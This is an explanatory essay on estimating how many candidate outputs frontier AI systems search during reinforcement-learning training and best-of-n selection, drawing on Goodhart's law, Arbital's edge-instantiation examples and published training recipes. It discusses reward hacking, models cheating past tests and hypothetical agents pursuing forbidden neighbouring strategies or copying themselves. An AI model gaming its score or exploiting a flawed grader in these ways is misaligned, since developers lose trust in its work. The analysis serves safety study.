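# Estimating how many candidates frontier AI systems search in training and use

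## Why the number of candidates matters

Developers train large language models partly by trial and selection. A model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Selection also happens after training, when a system drafts several answers to one question and returns the draft with the best score. A *candidate* is an attempt or draft that gets a score and could have won. A *contest* is a set of candidates in which one score determines one selection.

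Developers want correct and honest work, but the score usually reflects something they can measure instead, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a rater prefers one answer to another. The measurable score that selection acts on is the *proxy score*. Proxies are also common outside AI. In everyday examples from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, people care about education but measure test scores, or care about health but count steps. The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

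How much trouble it causes to select by an imperfect measure depends partly on the number of candidates. A teacher who picks the longer of two essays will usually get a passable one, but the longest of a billion texts will hardly be an essay at all. Many warnings about extreme AI behaviour concern selection of the second kind, and one reply is that real systems are much more like the first. Part of that disagreement is numerical and depends on how many candidates frontier systems, the most capable models of their day, actually go through.

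### Strange options at the top of the ranking

The best-known form of the warning comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia project that hosted much early writing on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend). Arbital's *Edge instantiation* names the hypothesis that, for most goals anyone might write down, the highest-scoring option is an extreme that the designers would not recognise as what they meant. The standard example began when Bill Hibbard proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that the top-scoring outcome would be a universe tiled with molecule-sized smiley faces. The score counts smiles and ignores their size, so making each one as small as possible produces the highest score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist,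 has made the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

Ambiguity in the word "smile" is a smaller part of the problem than it seems. Someone who picked one smile-like object at random might well get an ordinary smile. The strange objects are at the top of the ranking, and a process finds them by searching through the candidates.

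Obvious repairs do not remove the problem. In another of Arbital's examples, an artificial agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. Suppose the designers instead give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for anything less. An agent that maximizes its expected score can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron.

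Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* follows such repairs over several rounds. An AI with the goal of human happiness considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They then penalize a list of drugs, and it considers researching a new one. Each time, the best remaining option is the forbidden one's closest neighbour that the penalty's wording does not cover. The article gives preconditions for this pattern. The AI must be doing some kind of search, so that blocking one option leads to a similar one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours, which is why the pattern does not arise in tic-tac-toe. The designers must also lack an exact test for what they value.

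The arguments in both articles depend on how widely a system searches. Arbital calls edge instantiation much less severe for systems that are not advanced, and adds that a system may go from normal-looking solutions to extreme ones when it can search a wider range of options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, similarly says of Goodhart's law that a large and rich enough space is bound to contain options that work against the searcher. It adds that the worse forms of failure tend to appear only at higher levels of optimization, so a test run at low levels can miss them.

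### The bounded-search objection

The objection's first premise is that only a tiny fraction *p* of the options a system might propose are both harmful and high-scoring. For example, hardly any of the plans a model might write for filling a cauldron involve flooding the building. Its second premise is that the system generates only *n* candidates, where *n* is far smaller than 1/*p*. The system can only select an option it has generated, so it will almost always select an ordinary one, and probably a good one.

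This inference is sound. If *n* draws are independent and each has probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *np* while *np* is small. The risk therefore depends entirely on *n* and *p*. If *p* is one in a billion, the risk is about one in a million for a thousand draws and 63% for a billion, and at ten billion a harmful draw is nearly certain.

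The argument also assumes that every draw comes from the same fixed distribution. But a model that reasons its way to a loophole doesn't find it by chance. Training also shifts later candidates towards whatever scored well earlier, so *p* can rise as the search goes on.

The writers who come closest to the objection mostly make a slightly different claim. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that true maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. Grace imagines "weak pseudo-agents" made of a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y". Such a machine might tidy a house reliably, but there would be no reason to expect it to find new and strange ways of doing so. Grace also argues that if near-maximizers are hard to use without damage, buyers have a reason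 to prefer something milder. Grace is describing the kind of process a system runs and does not estimate *n*. Grace guessed that the training methods of 2022 produced something like the reflex machine, and added that the systems of that time were not the concern. The guess also predates the large reinforcement-learning runs of 2025 and 2026.

Grace's best-known example fits the counting frame fairly well. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out one component could ruin the result. Grace answered that faces could be called fragile in the same sense, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose, and showed eight generated faces, none of them hand-picked. But a face generator draws one sample from what it has learned, rather than searching billions of images for the one that a face detector rates highest. The example is decent evidence for the opening premise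 that ordinary draws are ordinary, but not for what happens when *n* is large.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to "argmax" reasoning, which models an AI as picking the highest-scoring option out of all possible ones. In a paragraph of *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen wrote that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader. Turner replied in the discussion under it by distinguishing an agent that uses evaluations to choose plans from an agent whose final aim is to make the evaluation come out high. Only the second would favor a plan that fools its own evaluator. Gillen then admitted to having misunderstood Turner's argument and promised to remove the paragraph. Turner's claim is about what a search aims at, so a system could consider very many plans and still be safe in this sense. Others take the claim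 to be about how much a system searches. One participant in *on the lethality of biased human reward ratings* had the impression that Turner and like-minded researchers were "just imagining much weaker optimization processes".

In a comment under Arbital's article on unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize some quantity minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design looks hopeless from the start. The article's author guessed that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space".

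Some researchers propose limiting search by design. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts from a distribution of trusted actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top slice. If it uses the top 10%, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution; if it uses the top 1%, the factor is at most 100. This is because restricting the choice to a top fraction *q* makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so expected harm can grow by at most a factor of 1/*q*. Similarly, keeping the best of *n* independent draws makes no action more than *n* times as likely, so expected harm can grow by at most a factor of *n*. This theorem formalizes the bounded-search objection, and its guarantee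 weakens in proportion to *n*.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where there are many picks. Gillen would set the size of the slice by how reliable the proxy has proved on ordinary cases, so that a system optimizes less where its knowledge of the goal is worse. A commenter warned that, in practice, it will always be tempting to allow a little more optimization. Taylor and Gillen were both proposing designs, and neither argument depends on existing systems already searching too little to cause harm.

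### Best-of-n and the vocabulary of training

Candidates are easiest to count in *best-of-n*, which draws *n* candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Even a small *n* helps. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* reports a significant gain in human preference from best-of-4.

Choosing from more candidates can lead to worse answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of human judgment and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used the imitations to select answers. As the selection got stronger, the gold score first rose and later fell. They fitted a curve to best-of-n results up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when tested up to 60,000. The decline was smaller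 for imitations trained on more data. The experiment used GPT-3-era models and an artificial judge, so the peak's location is weak evidence about current systems, but it did show the damage growing with the number of candidates, which is easy to count.

Most selection in training is more complicated. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers call the model in this role a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The *base policy* is the model before the optimization being measured. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Rarity must be defined relative to some distribution, and here that is the base policy's distribution. A behaviour that is one in a billion for the base policy may be common once training ends.

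A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task during training. It may be a single answer from a chatbot, or hours of work and hundreds of tool calls by a coding agent.

A *group* is the set of rollouts that the training program samples for the same task and compares with one another. In a common recipe, the program might sample 16 rollouts for one problem and compute their average score. It then updates the model to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Unlike in best-of-16, all 16 rollouts affect the model and none is the final answer.

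An *optimizer step* is one update of the parameters. It usually uses many groups of rollouts, so 64 groups of 16 would give 1,024 rollouts in one step. The next step samples from a slightly different model, so training differs from drawing repeatedly from a fixed distribution.

The *raw count* is the number of candidates before any correction. Comparing different kinds of search requires converting it to an *effective n*, the number of independent draws from the base policy whose best would reach the same score. The effective n can be much smaller than the raw count, since a thousand near-copies of one answer explore much less than a thousand independent answers. It can also be much larger, because many optimizer steps can move a model toward outputs that the base policy would almost never produce. Researchers measure this movement with KL divergence.

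### How far the best of n draws reaches

If the proxy scores of *n* independent candidates follow the same distribution, the best score will typically be near the level that one candidate in *n* exceeds, because several candidates will probably exceed a much lower level and probably none will exceed a much higher one. The level that one candidate in *n* exceeds is the *tail reach* of the search. A larger *n* raises it by an amount that depends on how quickly high scores become rarer.

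If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), high scores become rare very quickly. The share of candidates more than *x* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting that share equal to 1/*n* gives *x* ≈ √(2 ln *n*), which estimates how far above the mean the best of *n* candidates will score. The estimate is somewhat high (for a thousand draws it gives 3.7, while the true expected maximum is 3.2), but it correctly describes how the maximum grows with *n*.

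A power-law tail thins out much more slowly. Here the share of candidates above *x* is *x*^(−a), where a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. Setting this share equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = *n*^(1/a). When *a* is greater than 1, the expected maximum of many draws is this value times a constant, about 1.4 for *a* = 3 and 1.8 for *a* = 2. When *a* is 1 or less, the expected maximum is infinite.

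| Independent draws | Normal: expected maximum, in standard deviations | Power law, *a* = 3: *n*^(1/a) | Power law, *a* = 2: *n*^(1/a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| A million | 4.9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A billion | 6.1 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| A trillion | 7.1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A rough count of candidates is enough to estimate the best score when the distribution of scores has a thin tail, but it may be close to useless when the tail is heavy. If an analyst estimates a million draws and the right figure is a billion, the expected best score under a normal distribution rises from 4.9 to 6.1 standard deviations, or about a quarter. Under a power law with exponent 3, the same mistake makes the estimated best score too low by a factor of 10, and with exponent 2, by a factor of about 32.

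The shape of the tail also affects whether a high score indicates a high true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from the intuition that hard enough optimization of any imperfect proxy will fail, and from mathematical objections to it. A simple case supports the objections. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring candidate's true value is then, on average, half its score. That true value is about 3.4 with a million candidates and about 4.3 with a billion, so more search keeps helping, though by less than the proxy score suggests. If the error instead has a power-law tail with exponent 3, the largest error among a million candidates is around 100, while the best true value is still below 5. The top-scoring candidate is then selected for its error, and its true value is hardly better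 than that of a candidate picked blindly.

It is hard to know beforehand which case describes a real proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that gaps between the trained objective and the intended one are unavoidable, and that nobody can predict the point at which optimization will turn them into failure. A score distribution that looks normal over the first thousand samples may have a heavy tail that only a larger sample would reveal.

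Many scores in current training have a ceiling, so they have no long tail. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and passing by cheating earns the same score as passing honestly. Tail reach then matters little, and the number of candidates matters mainly because it raises the chance *np* of finding a cheat. That chance grows in proportion to the number of candidates until it nears certainty. If the base policy passes by cheating once in a billion attempts, a million independent attempts will almost certainly include no cheats, and a trillion will include about a thousand.

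## Deciding what counts as one candidate

All of these estimates need a value for *n*, and a single training run can supply several. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that the model writes one at a time). An outsider could count that step as one update, 32 questions, 512 answers or up to 17 million tokens.

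The test for a candidate, that it got its own score and could have won, settles most of this.

### Tokens, actions, rollouts and models

Tokens usually fail the test because most reinforcement learning on language models rewards the whole response, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. R1-Zero's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares whole responses within a group. Every token in a response gets the same credit, so a good line of algebra gets as much as a bad line after it. The model picks each token from a large vocabulary, but it does so by its own probabilities, not by the proxy score. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an algorithm should optimize the same unit that earns the reward. The paper's aim was to stop large training runs from collapsing, but the principle works just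 as well for counting candidates.

An agent's actions inside a task, such as a click or a search, are harder to classify. If the reward goes to the whole rollout, actions have the same status as tokens. *AdaStep* (2026) points out that training may then penalize useful actions in failed attempts and reinforce unhelpful ones in successful attempts. Some newer algorithms do compare actions. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) finds states that several rollouts reached and compares what followed from each choice, so those actions are candidates in a smaller comparison of their own. In a simulated shop, for example, opening the first item on the list might score higher than opening the second, and both might score higher than turning to the next page.

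Such contests are often missing because they require at least one other action that was taken in the same situation and led to a different outcome. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on simulated shopping and household tasks, with eight rollouts per group. When they compared only actions with matching histories, 33.7% of the shopping steps and 44.5% of the household steps had no usable comparison. Where comparisons do exist, counting actions increases the number of contests but not their size. Eight household rollouts of up to 50 steps contain up to 400 actions, but no action is compared with all the others.

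The whole rollout passes the test in nearly all current training, which makes it the natural unit.

A parameter setting usually doesn't count as a candidate, because each optimizer step replaces the old setting with a new one without comparing it to alternatives. Settings do count when developers save ten snapshots of a run and keep the one with the best test results. Likewise, a company that tests five models and releases the best has searched five candidates, and the million copies that customers then run don't add to that number. The best of ten models is usually not far ahead of the rest, because a model's average score over a large test suite varies much less than the score of a single answer.

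### A thousand small contests

Suppose a system receives a thousand prompts, drafts 16 answers to each and returns the highest-scoring draft for each prompt. It generates 16,000 candidates in total, but each is compared only with the 15 others for the same prompt, so the system has run a thousand best-of-16 searches, not one best-of-16,000 search.

A convenient measure of each contest's strength is *bits of selection*, the base-2 logarithm of effective n. Each doubling of n adds one bit, so best-of-16 gives 4 bits and best-of-16,000 would give about 14. If scores are normally distributed, the winner of 16 averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner of 16,000 would average about 4.0.

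Adding the bits across prompts gives 4,000, which is even more misleading. The sum reflects the chance, roughly one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, that the system would have matched all thousand winners if it had written a single draft for each prompt. But it doesn't mean that any individual answer is more extreme. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) noticed the same oddity in a machine that solves a puzzle with eight positions. Solving it once counts as 3 bits and solving it twice counts as 6, although the machine has not become any stronger. The commenter proposed dividing by the number of runs.

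Four bits is also a maximum, which best-of-16 reaches only if the score distinguishes between the drafts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a pass/fail score that half of the base policy's answers pass. Best-of-16 almost always returns a pass, but because a single draft already had a one-in-two chance of passing, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base policy never exceeds one bit, however many drafts the system writes. In GRPO, a group in which all 16 rollouts pass contributes no selection, because every rollout has the same score.

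### Contests that train one model

Contests between answers are no longer separate when they all change the same model. R1-Zero's training compared each answer only with the other 15 answers to the same question, but each step used all 32 groups to update the same parameters. A habit such as checking the result before giving it can therefore help with many questions, even though a good answer to one question is no use for the next. If the habit helps only slightly more often than it hurts, its benefit may be impossible to tell from luck in a single group of 16, but it accumulates over 32 groups a step and thousands of steps.

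R1-Zero gives some evidence of this. Its reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning. Even so, Guo and colleagues report that the model re-examined its own work more and more, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, which the team used to track progress, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Selection among answers to the training questions had produced a model that was also better at answering other questions.

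Bad habits transfer in the same way. If a flaw in the scorer affects every question, every contest rewards the same exploit. The DeepSeek team did not use neural networks to score reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such scorers in large training runs. They used learned scorers for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because they found that more steps with these scorers could lead to *reward hacking* (earning the score without doing the intended work).

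An estimator therefore needs two figures for the same run. Anything specific to one prompt competes only within that prompt's group of rollouts, while anything that transfers between prompts competes across something closer to the whole run. The second figure isn't simply the total number of rollouts, because 16,000 rollouts might provide a lot of evidence about a dozen habits rather than try 16,000 different ones.

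### Rounds that build on one another

If candidates are ranked by one score and only one is chosen, they all count toward the same total. Eight drafts from one machine and eight from another therefore make 16 candidates. The total is the same in a knockout with four heats of four drafts and a final among the heat winners, because the winner is still the best of the 16.

If developers retrain the model between the heats and the final until a single draft is typically as good as a heat winner, four drafts from the new model can replace the whole knockout. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, builds a training method on this idea. Let *F* be the share of the base policy's answers that score at or below some level. The probability that the best of *N* answers scores at or below that level is *F*ᴺ, because all *N* must do so. If the retrained model reproduces this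 best-of-*N* distribution exactly, the probability for the best of *N* of its answers is (*F*ᴺ)ᴺ, or *F* to the power *N*². Two rounds of best-of-*N* are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-*N*², and *M* rounds to best-of-*N*ᴹ.

Across successive rounds, bits therefore add and n multiplies. Ten rounds of best-of-2 have an effective n of 1,024, and thirty rounds have an effective n of about a billion, although each contest has only two candidates. Each round needs many contests, because the model must learn what winners look like across many prompts. But the total number of contests grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while effective n grows exponentially. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round makes a model only as good as best-of-*N* from the model it started with.

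The same principle applies in biology. Natural selection keeps chance improvements and builds on them, while shaking a box of atoms does not. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Optimization* (2008) to answer the creationist argument that such shaking will never produce a rabbit. The principle also applies within one answer, when a system writes a block of text several times, keeps the best version and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues say this generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an *n* ten times smaller.

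Multiplication fails when the next round cannot reproduce what made the last winner win, such as luck. If half of the winners' lead is luck, as with the noisy score described earlier, a model that learns to write like the winners starts the next round only half as far ahead. Multiplication also fails when scores reach a ceiling, because later rounds have nothing left to gain, or when the model copies its winners so closely that its new drafts barely differ from one another.

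*Information-Theoretic Distillation for Reference-less Summarization* (2024) shows how badly the rule can fail. In its experiment, a language model generated pairs of texts for training a summarizer and was then trained on the pairs that passed a set of automatic checks. The pass rate was 0.9% at the start, 58.5% after one round, and 59.8% after two. The original generator would need about 97 attempts to have a 58.5% chance of at least one pass, so the first round was worth an effective n of about 97. The second round raised effective n only to about 101. If it had multiplied effective n by another 97, practically every pair would have passed. The paper warns that repeated rounds can over-optimize the generator.

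### Selection and exposure

Much of what an AI system produces never goes through a selection process. An *exposure* is an occasion when a rare behaviour could occur even though nothing selects for it.

WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, is a clear case of selection. In one version, OpenAI had it produce 64 answers to a question and used a reward model to select one. Suppose that one answer in a million contains an invented quotation, and that the reward model scores such answers higher than any honest one. Best-of-64 then raises the chance that the user receives an invented quotation to nearly 64 in a million. A chatbot that answers a million questions with one draft each would illustrate exposure. About one invented quotation would probably turn up, but the chance per answer would stay at one in a million however many questions the chatbot answered.

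Most real systems combine the two, as in the example of a thousand prompts with 16 drafts each. If one draft in a million is a cheat that beats every honest answer, the chance that such a cheat appears among the thousand winners is about 1.6%, the same as in a single contest of 16,000 drafts. The total number of drafts is therefore the right count for estimating whether a particular cheat ever appears, but how extreme a typical returned answer will be depends only on the size of each contest.

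Ordinary conversations with users can become candidates later. If a developer collects a million of them and trains the next model on the ones users rated highest, all million count as candidates because the developer selected from among them.

### What the bits are relative to

The practice of measuring optimization in bits goes back to Yudkowsky's two essays of 2008. The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a ranking of outcomes and a distribution that says how likely each outcome would be without any optimization. It takes the probability, under that distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved:

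bits = −log₂ P(an unoptimized outcome ranks at least as high)

Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. OpenAI calculates the same quantity as a KL divergence. If a process keeps drawing until it gets an answer from the top sixteenth of the base policy's distribution, the KL divergence is ln 16, or about 2.8 nats (4 bits).

The figure depends entirely on the reference distribution. Each game played by the chess computer Deep Blue shows a great deal of optimization compared with random legal moves, but its programmers might reasonably regard all those games as the product of a single effort, writing the program. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one participant pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco represents different amounts of optimization. They thought that working out the right reference distribution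 was essentially the entire problem.

The difficulty is milder for language models because the base policy is a program that developers can sample, but they still have to specify which version of the model is the baseline. If reinforcement learning turns a one-in-a-billion coding exploit into a one-in-ten event, an answer that uses it represents 30 bits relative to the earlier model and 3.3 bits relative to the later one. Someone who reports that a deployed system "only does best-of-16" is using the later model as the baseline, which leaves out everything that training contributed.

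### Long searches that find little

Yudkowsky's formula doesn't include the number of attempts. A commenter under his essay compared producing ten million alternating bits with producing a music file of the same length that sounds nice. Only two outputs satisfy the first task, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Vastly more outputs satisfy the second task, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the short program, and that anyone guessing blindly would find it harder than the second.

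In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, David Manheim (2019) objected that a long search does not by itself indicate extreme results, because the problem may just be difficult or the search inefficient. Manheim was writing about gradient descent, which uses the local slope of the score to choose each step. In a few steps, it can reach a point that random guessing would almost never find, or it can spend a long time refining a mediocre solution while a far better one lies elsewhere. Manheim suggested looking instead for extreme proxy scores, or for extreme values in the solution itself.

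One commenter asked in reply about early stopping, which means ending training before the score peaks because the result often works better on new cases. Its success suggests that longer optimization and over-optimization often go together. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, proposed measuring how much training narrows the distribution of a network's possible weights. Manheim objected that this measure is hard to compare across different kinds of optimization.

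Abram Demski gave the best reply. He kept Yudkowsky's measure but dropped the picture of random search that had inspired it. Manheim agreed that the measure was correct in theory. On this view, the objection rules out raw counts but not effective n, which depends on the score a search reaches, not on how long the search took. A billion rollouts that barely improve the score have a small effective n. Nobody can read effective n off a training log, so an estimator has to measure how much the scores improved or justify a conversion from the raw count.

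Manheim's essay also gives a reason not to be too reassured by a small number of candidates. Suppose an optimizer has to fill a cup with water. The familiar failure is that it goes too far and overfills the cup. It might also move the cup next to a wall to catch more water, and break it against the wall. This second failure comes from changing something the designers had assumed would stay fixed, and it can happen after very little search.

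## Counting rollouts in reinforcement learning

If developers publish the recipe of a training run, the raw count is a product of three numbers:

rollouts = optimizer steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At 512 answers per step, the whole run produced about 5.3 million.

Other runs are much smaller. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents to resolve reported issues in real software projects. A training step usually used four tasks with eight rollouts each, and a run lasted 50 or 300 steps.

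| Recipe | Steps | Prompts per step | Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 32 | 16 | 5,324,800 |
| Amazon, long run | 300 | 4 | 8 | 9,600 |
| Amazon, short run | 50 | 4 | 8 | 1,600 |

All of these runs used GRPO, but the largest had more than 3,000 times as many rollouts as the smallest. An estimator who knows only that a model went through reinforcement learning can therefore infer very little about *n*.

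### The trouble with "batch size"

Papers often give a "batch size" in place of the last two numbers. Some count prompts and others count rollouts, so a reader who guesses wrong is off by a factor of the group size. R1-Zero's batch size was 512 answers. Someone who took it for 512 questions would multiply by the group size of 16 and get 8,192 answers per step and 85 million in total. The mistake is natural because 8,192 also appears in the recipe. The training program generated that many answers at a time, split them into 16 portions and used one portion per step.

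Another figure from the same run can show whether a number reported per step counts rollouts or tasks. Yan and colleagues checked their software with a 20-step run. Four groups of eight rollouts per step would make 640 rollouts, and the run completed exactly 640 gradings. If each step had instead used 32 tasks with eight rollouts each, the total would have been 5,120.

Such an error barely changes the expected best score if the score distribution has a thin tail, but it multiplies the expected number of rare cheats by 16.

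The number of rollouts per prompt can also be larger than the number compared with one another. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that receives an effort level between 1 and 100 with each prompt. In training, the program samples several responses at each of a few effort levels and compares each response only with others at the same level. Eight responses at each of four levels would therefore make 32 rollouts for one prompt, compared in four separate groups of eight.

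### Rollouts that training discards

The formula counts only the rollouts used in updates, but many training programs sample more and discard the rest. If a program samples 49,152 rollouts per step and trains on 16,384 of them, a count based on the training batch is too low by a factor of three. Over a thousand steps, the program would generate about 49 million rollouts and train on about 16 million.

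One reason to discard rollouts is that groups with identical scores give GRPO no training signal. DAPO, a training system that Yan and colleagues mention, filters these groups out.

In asynchronous training, the program keeps sampling while it updates the model. Short answers finish first and would dominate the earliest batches, so DeepSeek's software can discard some short answers. It also ignores tokens generated by a much older version of the model.

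Developers treat failures differently. When the infrastructure breaks during grading, Amazon's trainer grades the rollout again and samples a new one if there is still no verdict. DeepSeek treats a crash that the agent caused as a failed attempt, so the rollout stays in the count.

A discarded rollout belongs in the raw count if training would have reinforced it had it cheated successfully. For example, suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task it cannot yet solve honestly. All 16 fail, and the program discards the group. If one attempt had cheated its way past the tests, its score would have differed from the others, so the program would have kept the group and training would have made the cheat more likely. All 16 attempts were therefore part of the search, even though none of them changed the model.

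A group in which all 16 pass is different, because a cheat would earn the same score as the honest answers and drop out with them. A rollout that the program drops before scoring could not have been reinforced either, so it counts only as an exposure. An estimate of whether training would have found a rare cheat should therefore start from the 49,152 and subtract the unscored rollouts and those in groups where all 16 passed.

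### What a sandbox count contains

Companies that train agents sometimes publish a different number, the count of *sandboxes* they created. A sandbox is an isolated machine where an agent can run commands and edit files without affecting anything outside it. It starts from an *image*, a saved copy of the files a task needs, such as a software project and the tools to run it.

Amazon's figures are the most useful because Yan and colleagues break them down by use. Over two weeks in October 2026, the company's service, Sandman, created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. About 1.24 million hosted rollouts and the other 1.89 million were for grading, so the service created an average of 2.5 sandboxes for each one that hosted a rollout. When an agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes to the code, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. One rollout can use two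 grading sandboxes.

Even the 1.24 million is higher than the formula gives. Amazon grouped the runs into four campaigns. One had 32 runs of 50 steps, which at four groups of eight rollouts per step would make 51,200 rollouts, but it used 79,861 rollout sandboxes and 193,268 sandboxes in total. Another had 39 runs of 300 steps, for which the formula gives 374,400 rollouts, but it used 720,332 rollout sandboxes and 1.87 million sandboxes in total. The surplus is probably evaluations on held-out tasks, repeated attempts, and rollouts still unfinished when a run ended.

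The total is therefore four or five sandboxes per rollout in the formula for the three campaigns that used 16 processors per run. The ratio is 17 for the campaign that used 64 processors per run, most likely because the larger runs used more than four tasks per step. So the 3.13 million sandboxes correspond to at least half a million and at most 1.24 million rollouts that trained a model.

Retries can inflate a count further. In the campaign with 300-step runs, the system recorded 1,036,028 attempts to start an agent but produced only 720,332 sandboxes, because some requests failed and the software sent them again. A count based on the log of starts would be 44% too high.

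A sandbox count can be higher than the number of events it is supposed to measure, because some sandboxes go unused, or lower, because some are reused. In one test, the service created 891 grading sandboxes in advance, and 450 went unused. It cleaned and reused the other 441, which handled 784 completed gradings.

Each of the 122 runs trained a separate version of a model, and no version learned from another's rollouts. The search for each version therefore used about 10,000 rollout sandboxes on average.

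### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

The largest exact figure for a single model is 51,219,741 sandboxes, for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walk-through of Moonshot's technical report, gives this total for training and evaluation together. It also reports that the sandboxes were created from 1,505,678 images, which is about 34 sandboxes per image. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, which covers the same document, also puts the total at 51.2 million.

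Converting this total into rollouts takes some guesswork, because one rollout can use several sandboxes. Moonshot's software can copy a finished sandbox and score the copy, leaving the original undisturbed. If the total includes these copies and the overall ratio is close to Amazon's 2.5 sandboxes per rollout, Kimi K3 had about 20 million rollouts in sandboxes. If every sandbox hosted a training rollout, it had 51 million. The lower figure is more plausible, since some of the sandboxes were certainly used for evaluation.

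At 20 million rollouts, each image was used for about 13, or roughly one group. Moonshot seems to have spread its search over a very large number of tasks rather than trying a few tasks many thousands of times. If each image corresponds to one task, training compared rollouts within roughly 1.5 million small groups and used the results to update a handful of models. A trick that works on most coding tasks therefore had millions of chances to appear, compared with about a dozen for a trick that works on only one task.

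For Kimi K3, a sandbox count avoids counting long rollouts more than once, as a step count could. Moonshot's program pauses generation once a certain fraction of the rollouts has finished, updates the model, and resumes the unfinished rollouts in the next step. A long rollout can therefore span several steps, and adding up the rollouts in progress at each step would count it several times, even though it occupies a single sandbox throughout.

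DeepSeek publishes rates instead of a total. Its sandbox platform consists of several units. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. At that rate, one unit would create about 1.1 billion sandboxes a year.

Much of this is not training, because the platform is also used for evaluation and for constructing new tasks, which DeepSeek largely leaves to agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how this works for coding tasks. One agent picks a starting point in a software project and designs the task, and another sets up the environment and tests it. Several more then attempt the task, another looks for errors and loopholes, and a final agent fixes what it finds. All of this can happen before the task enters a training run. However, DeepSeek also trains its model to construct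 better tasks, with difficulty and correctness as the reward, so those rollouts belong in the count under their own proxy score.

DeepSeek's use of container images supports the same conclusion. (A container is a lightweight sandbox that shares the operating system's core with others on the machine.) In a sample from early 2026, the median image served only three sandboxes within a job. Three is too few for a group of 8 or 16 rollouts, so a good part of the traffic was probably evaluation or task-checking.

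Since version 4.1, DeepSeek has also used two sandboxes for every agent rollout, one for the agent and its tools and another for the program that manages it. Even if a unit were used only for training, its 3 million sandboxes would support at most 1.5 million such rollouts a day.

Some rollouts don't need their own sandbox. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem directly with the known result. For short coding exercises, the DeepSeek platform runs submissions in existing containers and cleans up afterwards. Counting only sandboxes would miss most of the rollouts in a run like R1-Zero's.

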